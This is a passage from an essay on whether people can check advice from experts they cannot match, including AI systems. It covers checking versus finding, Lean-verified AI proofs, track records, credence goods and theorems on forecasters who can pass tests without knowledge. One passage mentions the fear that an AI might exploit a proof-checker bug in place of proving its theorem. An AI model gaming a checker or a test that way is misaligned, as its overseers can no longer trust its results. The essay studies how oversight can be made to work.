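The objection is correct, and it means the principal can usefully ask for reasons he can follow as well as a recommendation. A programmer who wants others to see that his program halts, for example, can write it without loops. The popular belief that checking an answer is easier than finding one has a precise, provable form even for statements about programs, the subject of Wentworth's counterexample. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato showed in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification* that finding true statements about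 what programs do is harder than checking statements already supplied.

However, the blank sheet of paper does not help Machiavelli's prince, because the trick requires a checker who can do the finder's work, and he cannot. Checking is never harder than finding, but it may be just as hard, and so also beyond him.

### The buyer of a refrigerator

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth returned to the disagreement. He guessed that Christiano thinks checking is easy in general, though several commenters, including some who share Christiano's outlook, denied this was his view. Wentworth believes most things in his house have flaws that he didn't notice when he bought them and would have paid to avoid. For example, his neck sometimes hurts because his chair, desk and screen are badly placed, but the pain starts long after he sits down, and he has to work out the cause.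 Since buyers don't notice such faults, manufacturers have little reason to correct them.

When a commenter asked whether he still believed that P ≠ NP, he said he did, but that most real problems, such as buying a refrigerator, are not in NP. To put that problem in NP, he would have to write down a precise test that a refrigerator passes only if it is the best one for him according to his long-term values. He has no idea how to do this, because those values are not quite the same as what he says he wants or what he actually chooses. He also could not check an AI's mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator was the best for him, since he would not know whether the proof made the right assumptions about his values.

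One reply was that checking can be easier than finding and still be hard, so hidden faults in a refrigerator count against the principle only if the buyer would find it easier to build a better one than to notice them. Another commenter said he could tell that his pepper grinder ground pepper without knowing how to make one, which is Aristotle's point about the householder. Wentworth answered that the properties we can easily check rarely include all the ones we care about.

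A third commenter objected to the talk of NP because choosing a refrigerator is not a very hard computation. It becomes a mathematical problem only once someone has written down what makes one refrigerator better than another, and that person can then score them all and buy the best. The objection is right, but it strengthens Wentworth's case as a point about advice, because most of the work is in writing down the standard.

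The example also gives some reason to doubt that the patient with the bad knee can judge better than her surgeon whether the operation is worth the recovery. If Wentworth is right, she may be mistaken about this, and a surgeon who has watched hundreds of people recover may know better how she will feel in a year. She still has some advantage over him, because she can reject an operation that would keep her from her daughter's wedding, just as a person who cannot define a good refrigerator can reject one that doesn't fit in the kitchen.

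### Which kinds of advice are easy to check

The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, listed five conditions that make solutions easy to check:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. A check takes only seconds.
3. One can check many solutions at once.
4. The result of the check corresponds closely to how good the solution is.
5. One can rank solutions by quality, and not just pass or fail them.

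Wei wanted to predict what AI would learn to do. AI systems learn from huge numbers of attempts, and each attempt needs a score, so he expected AI to solve every solvable task that is easy to check. The third condition matters mainly for that prediction, because a principal seldom has thousands of proposals to judge. The other four conditions are useful for sorting advice. The sudoku, the program and the diet in the table are Wei's own examples.

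| What the adviser offers | Do people agree on what is good? | How soon can the principal tell? | How well does the check match the quality? | Can he rank rival proposals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A completed sudoku | Yes | In a minute or less | Perfectly | No, each is right or wrong |
| A computer program, with tests | Mostly | In minutes | As well as the tests cover its uses | Yes, by the tests they pass |
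| A knee operation | Mostly, but patients weigh the recovery differently | After months | Poorly in a single patient, whose knee might have healed anyway | Only with records of many patients |
| A new diet | Mostly | After years | Poorly without a large trial | Only with large trials |
| An alliance with France | No | After years, when it is too late | Poorly, since nobody sees what neutrality would have brought | Only by argument |

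The length of the advice has little to do with its place in the table. Wei remarks that proposing a diet of only bison and broccoli takes a moment, but finding out whether it is healthy takes years. Some tasks fall in between because checking them takes about as long as doing them. His example is adding two 900-digit numbers, which one checks by adding them again.

Wei also points out that preparation can make a task easier to check. Anyone with an answer key can mark a difficult mathematics test, and a programmer with enough good test cases can quickly judge a program that would be tedious to read. Similarly, a principal could decide before hearing any advice what result he would count as a success and how he would measure it. This also makes it harder for the adviser to persuade him afterwards that a poor result was what he wanted.

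But somebody has to write the answer key, and a test covers only what its author thought of. Wei says any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works properly. A layperson can see whether the photographs load, but would not notice if the site leaked their password.

### A proof that nobody has read

Mathematical proofs meet Wei's conditions very well once written in a language that a computer can check. In one such language, Lean, a small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. In 2026, AI systems used Lean to prove theorems that no human had been able to prove.

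The most famous example is the Riemann Hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It says that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood ones. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of uncommented Lean. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea and admits that he has not mastered large parts of the argument. He decided not to publish a prose version, which ran to more than 250,000 pages, and nobody can yet explain the proof from beginning to end.

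Specialists nevertheless needed only a day to establish that the proof was correct. On 21 November, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, declared their "full confidence" in it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of volunteers had compiled the code, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof. One checker took less than 28 minutes to check the whole proof, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). Alpöge and Claude had taken about six weeks to find the proof, after other mathematicians had failed for 167 years.

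Step 4 is plainly false here. The mathematicians who accepted the proof could not have found it, but they did not need to understand it or trust Claude to know it was right.

The case also bears on Wentworth's worry about adversaries, because Lean's developers plan for them. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious and recommends stricter checks for them. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers that year, and that some people feared an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving its theorem. He had not seen one try this without being asked to. He responded by writing a checker with a formal proof that it can never accept a false theorem, and the volunteers used it on the Riemann proof.

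Such a checker rejects anything that is not completely clear, as Christiano recommends. It can be this strict because the adviser does the extra work. No human author would have spelled out an argument in 17 million lines, but Claude could. The mathematicians could therefore demand complete clarity without being limited to a proof they might have found themselves.

### Whether the statement is the one people meant

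Lean can establish that a statement follows from the axioms, but not that it is the statement somebody had in mind. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example on his blog, Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard writes a short version in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

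This mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If an author defines a kind of number by conditions that no number can meet, then anything he says about all such numbers is true, since there are none, and Lean will accept his proof of it.

The risk was very small for the Riemann Hypothesis. People had written the formal statement before the AI proof existed, in a project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025). Number theorists had examined it, and two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. Humans therefore had to read a few definitions instead of 17 million lines.

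Other statements require much more reading. According to Buzzard, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond what Mathlib provides. The company Axiom announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions written by AI, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked carefully that the definitions of some of the most complicated groups are correct. He thinks the best evidence for the statement's correctness is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable, because a mistake in a definition would probably have made the theorem false. But it means people are relying on the proof to check the statement, when they had hoped to judge the proof's value by reading the statement.

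Sometimes the theorem that was checked is not the paper's main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who heard that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did. A commenter on the Computational Complexity post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) warned that people who do not know Lean don't know what they have formalised. They can ask someone who does, but then they have to choose whom to trust.

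This problem is much older than AI. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis doubted that formal proofs would ever matter as much for software as proofs do for mathematics, partly because specifying what a real program should do is complicated. AI has since made the proofs much easier to produce, but Wentworth still says that formally specifying code he might order from a contractor would take at least as much work as writing it.

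Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann Hypothesis says, even though no one has proved it, but the senator has no such agreed statement to start from. Before a computer could check a proof that the French alliance was best for Venice, someone would have to define "best for Venice", decide how many years to count and how much risk to accept, and write down how the king of France would behave. The king's behavior is a prediction, and no proof can make it true. If the senator leaves all this to his adviser, the checked proof will protect him from mistakes in logic, but the adviser could have chosen definitions and assumptions that lead to any conclusion he liked.

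## Judging an adviser by past results

A senator who cannot check a plan for an alliance can still ask how the adviser's earlier plans turned out. This is the second reply to Machiavelli, and it rejects step 5, the claim that a principal cannot recognise good advice from what he knows about the advisers. Goldman gave the reply its best-known form in his paper on experts, where he asks how a *novice* should choose between two experts who contradict each other. For Goldman, a novice has no opinions in the experts' field, or none he trusts enough to use in judging them. The novice also has to decide before he could learn the field himself.

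### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might have:

1. the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
2. agreement from other experts
3. appraisals by people who know the field, including degrees and other credentials
4. signs that an expert has an interest in the answer or a bias
5. the experts' *track records*, meaning their past answers set against what turned out to be true

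A statement is *exoteric* if a novice can find out whether it is true, and *esoteric* if it belongs to the experts' field and he cannot. Most premises in the experts' arguments are esoteric, so the arguments are hard for him to use. He may still learn something from how the experts answer each other's objections.

The number of experts who agree on a claim can mislead a novice, even though it is easy to count. Suppose an expert is four times as likely to believe a claim when it is true as when it is false. A novice who thought the claim as likely true as false should now give odds of 4 to 1 in its favour. If a second, equally reliable expert independently agrees, the odds rise to 16 to 1. But if the second expert is a disciple who believes whatever the first one believes, the odds stay at 4 to 1, even though the disciple is as reliable as his master. Goldman shows that a disciple's agreement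 also adds nothing if he follows his master only 40% of the time, but just as often when the master is wrong as when he is right.

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because examiners pass students who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners accept. Evidence of an adviser's interests, on which Machiavelli's test for ministers also relies, is often the easiest for a novice to get. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A bias that a whole field shares is much harder for an outsider to notice.

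### How an esoteric statement becomes exoteric

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, but they seem to raise Plato's problem again. To check an expert's past answers, the novice has to know the right ones, which by definition a novice doesn't.

Goldman answers that a statement can be esoteric (impossible for a novice to check) at one time and exoteric (possible to check) at another. His example, which is not a real astronomical forecast, is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to see. If someone repeatedly makes statements that others cannot yet check and that turn out to be true, a novice can infer that this person has some special information and a method for using it. The novice can verify the expertise this way without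 acquiring it or knowing what the method is.

Hardly anyone alive today will be able to check astronomers' eclipse forecasts for the 2130s. People still have reason to believe those forecasts, because astronomers have correctly predicted so many earlier eclipses.

The argument also covers repairs. Someone who doesn't know how to mend an air conditioner can watch a technician work on it and tell that the repair worked by feeling the cold air. Goldman adds that the system should recover faster than untreated systems do. This is easy to judge with an air conditioner because it never mends itself. With a fever, the novice has to know how long untreated fevers last, which he can learn by observing many untreated patients, without studying medicine.

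An expert might also have succeeded by luck. Goldman replies that many of the questions experts answer have so many possible answers that luck is an unlikely explanation. A doctor chooses among tens of thousands of medicines, and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon had to find a series of steps that worked among indefinitely many that did not.

A few good records can support trust in many other experts. A novice who has verified some experts can reasonably trust the people they have trained and those they vouch for. Goldman doesn't claim that this always works. A juror, for instance, cannot leave the courtroom to look up the expert witnesses' records. Goldman calls his overall conclusion "decidedly mixed".

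### Han Feizi's ruler

Long before Machiavelli, the Chinese prince Han Fei (c. 280–233 BC) proposed a way of governing that relied on the same idea. A minister makes a proposal, and the ruler assigns him a task based on it. The ruler later compares the result with the proposal, then rewards the minister if the two match and punishes him if they don't. Watson's translation, *Han Feizi*, says of such a ruler that "though he is not wise himself, he is the corrector of the wise".

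This is almost the opposite of Machiavelli's rule, since Machiavelli's unwise prince cannot correct his counsellors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legalism in Chinese Philosophy*, Han Fei designed his system for average rulers, because hereditary succession seldom produces brilliant ones. The historian Angus Graham remarked that an elementary computer could do everything the system requires of the ruler.

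Some of Han Fei's other instructions make the comparison of words and results more reliable. The ruler should give each office to one man, so that it is clear who produced each result. He should keep his ministers from talking to each other, and hide his own wishes so that they cannot shape their proposals to please him.

However, the system has a serious drawback. Watson explains that the ruler punishes a man who does more than his office calls for as well as one who does less. A general who is certain he can take one city, and thinks he could probably take three, will therefore promise one and stop when he has taken it. The ruler can rely on what his generals tell him, but he never learns that they could probably have taken two more cities. He also has to choose which proposals to try before there are any results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a comparison with a modern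 call for bids. Even a buyer who can hold the winning bidder to his promises has to choose among the bids first.

Han Fei died because the king of Qin chose badly between advisers. The king admired Han Fei's writings and was delighted to receive him, but the minister Li Si warned that Han Fei would always be loyal to his own state. The king had Han Fei imprisoned, and Li Si sent him poison before the king could change his mind. Li Si was predicting what Han Fei would do, so the king had no result to check the warning against.

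### What the record has to contain

A record gives a principal good reason to trust the next piece of advice only if it meets five conditions:

1. He can see how the earlier advice turned out.
2. He can see this before he has to decide.
3. He can tell how much of the outcome was due to the advice.
4. The record contains many outcomes.
5. The earlier cases were similar to the present one.

A weather forecaster is easy to judge by past results because her forecasts come due every day, anyone can see whether it rained, and the forecast has no effect on the rain.

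Advice about what to do is harder to check than a prediction, because a Venetian senator who votes to ally with France never learns how neutrality would have turned out. He can ask the adviser to make predictions along with the recommendation, such as that France will still be keeping the treaty in three years, and check those later. But an adviser might correctly predict whether France will keep the treaty and still be wrong that Venice should sign it.

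An adviser's record depends on the questions they answered as well as on their ability. Huang notes in *Track Records* that a leading scientist who takes on only extremely difficult problems may have a worse record than a less able colleague. A minister who has been right about grain prices for twenty years may know nothing about the king of France.

### How many results are enough

Suppose an adviser makes yes-or-no forecasts on questions where a guesser would be right half the time. If he is right 60% of the time, he is worth listening to, but the principal will need a long record to find this out. Let the principal set a test that a guesser has at most a 5% chance of passing and this adviser has an 80% chance of passing. The standard formula for the number of forecasts is

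n ≈ [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 150.

The figures 1.645 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With 150 forecasts, a guesser gets 75 right on average and the adviser gets 90. If the principal sets the pass mark at 86, the guesser will pass about 4% of the time and the adviser a little under 80% of the time. At ten forecasts a year, the test takes fifteen years. With only 20 forecasts, the pass mark would have to be 15, and the adviser would fail seven times out of eight.

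Great skill takes far fewer forecasts to detect. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, eight are enough, with a pass mark of seven. But Machiavelli's prince has to choose between counsellors, who may differ only slightly. If one is right 60% of the time and another 55%, he needs about 1,200 forecasts from each to tell them apart by the same standard.

Past results are also a weak guide to rare disasters. If a counsellor's advice failed 1% of the time, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a prince who sees such a record cannot confidently rule out a failure rate of 1%. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in the next hundred decisions is 63%. Even 300 successes therefore give limited assurance to a prince who would lose his state after one failure.

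The prince also has to know how he heard of the counsellor. If 1,000 people guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so on average about one will. If the prince meets only that person, he will see a perfect record, though that person's next forecast is no better than a coin toss. Goldman's point about questions with many answers only partly solves this problem. Picking the one effective medicine out of a thousand at random is about as unlikely as guessing ten yes-or-no answers correctly. But if a thousand healers each try a different medicine, one will still find the cure by luck.

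These calculations assume that the adviser does not choose his forecasts in order to pass the test.

### Goods whose quality the buyer never learns

Even a long record does not help when the principal never finds out whether the advice was good. An adviser might persuade Venice to build fifty warships to deter the Turks. If the Turks then do not attack, the fleet may have deterred them, or they may never have planned to attack.

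Economists call goods of this kind *credence goods*. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) defines them as goods whose buyer can tell afterwards whether his problem has gone away, but not whether he needed what the seller recommended. By contrast, a buyer can inspect clothes before paying for them and learns how good a wine is by drinking it. The usual example of a credence good is a car repair. A mechanic can replace parts that were fine (*overtreatment*), charge for a filter he never changed (*overcharging*), or do too little to fix the car (*undertreatment*). The driver will notice only undertreatment, so a mechanic who overtreats or overcharges still adds a success to his record when the car runs.

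There is some evidence from medicine that expertise protects people from bad advice. Dulleck and colleagues cite a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors' families are harder to talk into an unnecessary operation, though they may also differ from other patients in other ways.

Dulleck and colleagues then created such a market in the laboratory, with 936 participants. Each customer had a problem that needed either a cheap or an expensive treatment, and only the seller knew which. The researchers ran sixteen versions of the market, which differed in four respects:

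| What the researchers added | What it meant | Effect on efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | The seller had to provide a treatment that solved the problem | Crucial |
| Verifiability | The seller could charge only for the treatment he had provided | Minor at best |
| Reputation | Customers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before | Little |
| Competition | Customers could choose among several sellers | None without liability, though prices fell and trade increased |

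Reputation is the closest of the four to a track record, but a weak one, because customers knew only how a seller had treated them. However, Dulleck and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Huck, Lünser and Tyran in which buyers learned the quality of the goods after buying them. Reputation did help there, and it made no difference whether buyers knew every seller's whole history or only their own dealings. This suggests that the kind of good matters more than the number of dealings a buyer knows about.

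The result for liability supports Machiavelli's remark that men are good only under necessity. But the experiment's rules made undertreatment impossible, whereas a prince would have to notice and punish it himself. Liability also doesn't stop the seller from recommending more treatment than the buyer needs.

A more recent experiment shows how often sellers do this. *Overpricing and Fairness in Markets for Credence Services* (Vranceanu, Lamiraud and Bouhlel, 2026) had 220 students play 24 rounds as experts or customers, with a new partner each round. A third of the problems were severe and the rest mild. An expert who used the cheap solution on a severe problem paid a large penalty. Customers learned whether the expert had solved their problem, but not which solution he had used. About 60% of experts exaggerated when they saw a mild problem, and only about 5% never lied. Customers accepted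 about 80% of the high-priced offers.

In that market, a list of the experts' recommendations could have exposed the liars, though a list of the problems they solved would not have. An honest expert who diagnoses without error reports a severe problem to a third of his customers, while one who exaggerates 60% of the mild problems reports a severe one to 73%. By the standard used above for forecasts, nine customers who compared their diagnoses could tell the two experts apart by treating six or more severe diagnoses as a sign of exaggeration. They could do this only because they knew the true share of severe problems, which people outside the laboratory seldom know.

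### Whether reading a record takes expertise

Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that all of Goldman's kinds of evidence have a similar gap. A driver whose new brake pads work well has evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but little evidence that the old ones needed replacing. He could ask how often his friends' mechanics recommend new pads, but his friends may drive differently or on different roads. To settle the matter, he would need to assign a large sample of drivers to mechanics at random.

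Past results are harder to judge in public disputes, because experts disagree even about what happened. During the COVID pandemic, economists accused epidemiologists of ignoring the indirect harm that lockdowns did to health. The evidence from earlier recessions conflicts. Levy cites estimates that the 2008 recession led to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in richer countries, but also evidence that overall mortality tends to fall in a recession. If experts cannot agree on deaths, which are among the easiest outcomes to count, a novice has little hope of checking anyone's predictions.

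Levy thinks the other kinds of evidence are no more helpful to a novice. To tell whether scientists' agreement is independent enough to count as evidence, the novice would have to know how much scientists in that field should rely on each other, and only people in the field know that. Both sides in long-running disputes have members with excellent credentials, and each accuses the other of financial bias. Levy compares a novice who tries to weigh this evidence to an expert who pronounces on a field outside his own. We distrust such experts, and the novice knows even less than they do.

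Levy accepts that people use Goldman's criteria, but thinks they use them only to extend trust they already have. A person who trusts a university trusts its graduates, and a person who trusts a television channel that denies climate change trusts the experts it invites. The second may check credentials as carefully as the first. The criteria therefore cannot show which of them was right to trust their original source.

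Goldman persuasively replies that a person who saw an eclipse arrive at the predicted minute did not have to trust a university first. He can start from such cases and extend his trust to other astronomers. Levy might answer that most people learn from someone else what an expert predicted and when. That is usually true of a newspaper reader, but much less true of Han Fei's ruler, who heard the proposal himself, wrote it down and waited for the result.

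Levy also concedes that some records are easy to read, but he adds that people have usually already settled the disputes those records could resolve. The disputes he discusses are the ones that records failed to settle, which explains why records look so useless in them. When a record does settle the matter, as when one of two mechanics repairs far more cars successfully, the choice no longer looks like a dispute. Levy's argument is therefore strong against a novice who hopes to resolve a public controversy by looking up records, but much weaker against a principal who has dealt with the same adviser for years.

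### When the advisers read each other's records

Huang raises a problem that would remain even if everyone could see and understand every record. In her computer model, simulated scientists estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round, the scientists each toss the coin once and update their estimates, some more accurately than others. They also take account of the opinions of the colleagues with the best records, those whose forecasts of earlier tosses were closest. For comparison, Huang ran a version in which the scientists rated each other by their records but formed their opinions only from their own tosses.

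The scientists who followed the best records ended up less accurate on average than those who relied on themselves. Early on, some of them had good records by luck, and their errors spread as others moved towards their opinions. Once everyone held similar opinions, the records could no longer show who was better. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, estimates of 70% and 72% produce almost identical scores. By the same statistical standard as before, it would take about 13,000 tosses to tell which was closer.

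When the scientists waited 50 rounds before listening to each other, following the records greatly improved their accuracy. Having half of them choose at random whom to listen to helped only modestly, because it also made them listen to people who were often wrong. Huang points out that waiting is often impractical, since many questions don't produce a new result every day.

Goldman could reply that the harm comes from advisers who copy each other, and that his rule about disciples already warns against counting copied opinions. His novice also differs from Huang's scientists, because the novice consults experts without being one. A prince who keeps his counsellors' records to himself and stops them from conferring, as Han Fei recommends, will not prompt them to copy each other.

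The reply does not justify Goldman's step from trusting a few verified experts to trusting the people they recommend. In Huang's model, the scientists whose opinions others sought most were much less reliable guides to the truth once everyone had begun to follow the leaders. So a patient who asks several surgeons to name the best one also needs to know whether they have tracked that surgeon's results themselves or are repeating a reputation based on a few early successes.

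## Tests that an ignorant or strategic adviser can pass

The track-record calculations assumed that an adviser says what he expects to happen. A *strategic adviser* instead chooses what to say in order to pass the principal's test, and he may know a great deal about the subject or nothing. Economists and statisticians have proved theorems about which tests such an adviser can pass. Most concern probability forecasts, which are hard to check because a single dry day doesn't refute a forecast of a 70% chance of rain.

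### A forecast of 50% every day

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events he gives a probability p happen about a fraction p of the time. It should rain on about 70% of the days for which he forecast a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability he uses. Someone who knows the true probabilities will pass this test in the long run, and a principal can apply it without knowing any meteorology.

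A useless forecaster can pass a calibration test. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) give the example of a place where it rains every other day. A forecaster who gives a 100% chance of rain before each wet day and 0% before each dry day is perfectly calibrated. So is one who says 50% every day, but his forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

Foster and Hart recommend the *Brier score* instead. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so a lower score is better. It is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. The calibration score measures how far each forecast is from the actual frequency of rain on the days when the forecaster gave it. The refinement score measures how much the weather varied among days with the same forecast.

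| Forecast before wet days / dry days | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% / 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The forecaster who says 75% and 25% is badly calibrated, but he has found the pattern. A principal who notices that it always rains when the forecaster says 75% can treat that 75% as 100% from then on. Foster and Hart prove that this kind of correction works for any forecaster and any weather. The principal replaces each forecast with how often it rained on earlier days with the same forecast, and in the long run this lowers the Brier score by the full calibration score. A principal who knows nothing about the weather can therefore supply the calibration himself and needs the expert only for the refinement.

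The Brier score has no natural pass mark. If rain were as unpredictable as a fair coin, nobody could score better than about 0.25 in the long run, which is also the score of a forecaster who always says 50%. A principal who sees a score of 0.25 can't tell whether his forecaster is ignorant or the weather is unpredictable.

### Calibration without any knowledge

The man who always said 50% was calibrated only because it rained on half the days. But in 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing can guarantee calibration whatever the weather. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that their paper took seven years to appear, and that several journals rejected it without review because the result "cannot be true".

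A forecaster has to randomise to guarantee calibration. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) explains why no fixed rule is enough. An opponent who knows the rule and controls the weather can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so the forecasts will be badly wrong. But if the forecaster picks between two forecasts by chance, the opponent has to choose the weather without knowing which one he will announce.

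Pomatto, in *Calibration and Approachability*, describes a simple version of the method. The forecaster only ever says 25% or 75%. He passes if it rains on no more than half of the days when he says 25% and on at least half of the days when he says 75%. He keeps track of two errors:

- the *excess*, which is the number of rainy days among his 25% days, minus half the number of 25% days
- the *shortfall*, which is half the number of his 75% days, minus the number of rainy days among them

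If the excess is zero or less, he says 25%. If the shortfall is zero or less, he says 75%. If both are positive, he says 25% with probability shortfall / (shortfall + excess), and otherwise 75%.

Suppose that he has said 25% on 40 days, of which 26 were rainy, and 75% on 60 days, of which 27 were rainy. The excess is 26 − 20 = 6 and the shortfall is 30 − 27 = 3, so he says 25% with probability 3/9 = 1/3. If it rains, the excess grows by 1/2 with probability 1/3, and the shortfall falls by 1/2 with probability 2/3. The expected changes are +1/6 and −1/3. If it stays dry, they are −1/6 and +1/3. Weighted by the size of the errors, they cancel out in either case. If it rains, for example,

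6 × 1/6 − 3 × 1/3 = 0.

So the sum of the squares of the two errors grows on average by at most (1/2)² = 1/4 a day, whatever the weather. After 10,000 days the sum will average at most 2,500, so each error will typically be no more than about 50 days, or half a percent of the record. The forecaster needs no knowledge of meteorology to do this, only his own past record and a source of random numbers.

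Hart's proof covers finer forecasts and gives a more general reason. If the forecaster knew how his opponent chose the weather, he could announce the true probability of rain each day and be calibrated. John von Neumann's minimax theorem applies to games with finitely many moves in which both sides may randomise. It implies that if a player can do well against any strategy he knows his opponent is using, he also has a single strategy that does as well against all of them. So the forecaster can randomise in a way that keeps him calibrated in any weather. Hart shows that 1,000 days are enough to bring the forecaster's expected average calibration error down to 10 percentage points.

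### Stricter tests

*Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) analyses a test that looks harder to pass. Suppose an adviser states a probability for each of the 1,024 possible sequences of wet and dry days over the next ten days. He passes if he gave the sequence that occurs a probability higher than 1/1,024, which is the probability it would have if all the sequences were equally likely.

An ignorant adviser can pick one sequence at random, declare it impossible, and give each of the others a probability of 1/1,023. He fails only if that sequence occurs, which has a chance of 1 in 1,024.

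The principal could demand that the adviser beat the benchmark by a wide margin, but he would then fail honest experts whenever the weather is close to random. Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that this problem is general. Suppose a test reaches its verdict in a finite time and passes anyone who states the true probabilities at least 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are. Then an adviser who knows only how the test works can pass it with a probability as close to 95% as he likes. The reason is again the minimax theorem. An adviser who knew how the outcomes arose could pass by stating the true probabilities, so one without this knowledge can do almost as well by choosing his forecasts at random from a suitable distribution.

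*Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) extended the result to tests that reject an adviser based only on the forecasts he has made so far and the outcomes up to then. An ordinary track record contains only these forecasts and outcomes.

A novice can still recognise an astronomer by his correct eclipse predictions, as Goldman argues, because nobody can name the minute of an eclipse by randomising. The theorems don't cover a test that demands such precision, because it would reject true experts in some fields, such as a man who correctly says that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. The principal can safely demand precision from astronomers because he already has reason to think that eclipses are predictable, but he has no such reason in the case of alliances. If he dismisses every counsellor who cannot say for certain what France will do, he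 may dismiss the only one who knows that the chance of betrayal is 60%.

Pomatto generalizes this solution by having the principal accept only theories of a certain kind. Suppose the principal knows that the chance of rain is the same every day, but not what it is, and makes the adviser name it in advance. An ignorant adviser would like to start at 50% and adjust his forecasts as the results come in, but the principal can reject changing forecasts at once because he knows the chance is constant. The adviser has to guess a single figure, and a long record will expose a bad guess. In *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010), the adviser must name a date by which he will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction. An ignorant adviser can't manipulate this test, but it also works only if the principal can rule out some theories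 beforehand. Both tests therefore require the principal to know something about the subject, though much less than the expert does.

### A complete theory in advance

A principal who cannot rule out any theories can ask for more than a daily forecast. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) describes a test in which the adviser hands over his whole theory before he sees any outcomes. The theory must give the probability of rain after every possible history of wet and dry days. That is 1,023 probabilities for ten days and more than a billion for thirty, so in practice he would have to supply a formula. The principal can then use the forecasts the adviser would have made in situations that never arose.

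Pomatto explains the idea in his lectures with swans. An adviser gives a theory of how likely each swan they see is to be white or black. The principal finds a number n for which the theory gives less than a 5% chance that the first n swans are all white and a black one turns up later. He rejects the theory if this happens, so he rejects the true theory less than 5% of the time. An ignorant adviser may choose at random from a long list of theories, each with its own n. But if the first black swan appears after a run of white swans longer than the largest n, every theory on the list fails.

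The test proves that an ignorant adviser cannot pass every test, but it would be of little use to a prince. A prince who sees only white swans never reaches a final verdict, and the sequences that expose an ignorant adviser may be very unlikely. Olszewski and Sandroni construct a stronger test that catches such an adviser on "most" sequences, but they mean "most" in a topological sense unrelated to probability. They point out that if the adviser can draw up a finite list of processes that includes the real one, he can randomise and almost certainly pass.

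### Two forecasters and one record

Testing becomes much easier when two advisers forecast the same events. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) describes a test in which the principal groups cases by the pair of forecasts. Suppose that in many months one economist gives a 40% chance of rising unemployment and another gives 30%. Unemployment can't rise in both 40% and 30% of those months, so at least one economist must fail. An expert who knows the true probabilities will pass, however the other adviser behaves. If one adviser is such an expert, an ignorant rival will fail unless the true process belongs to a set that is small in the same topological sense as before.

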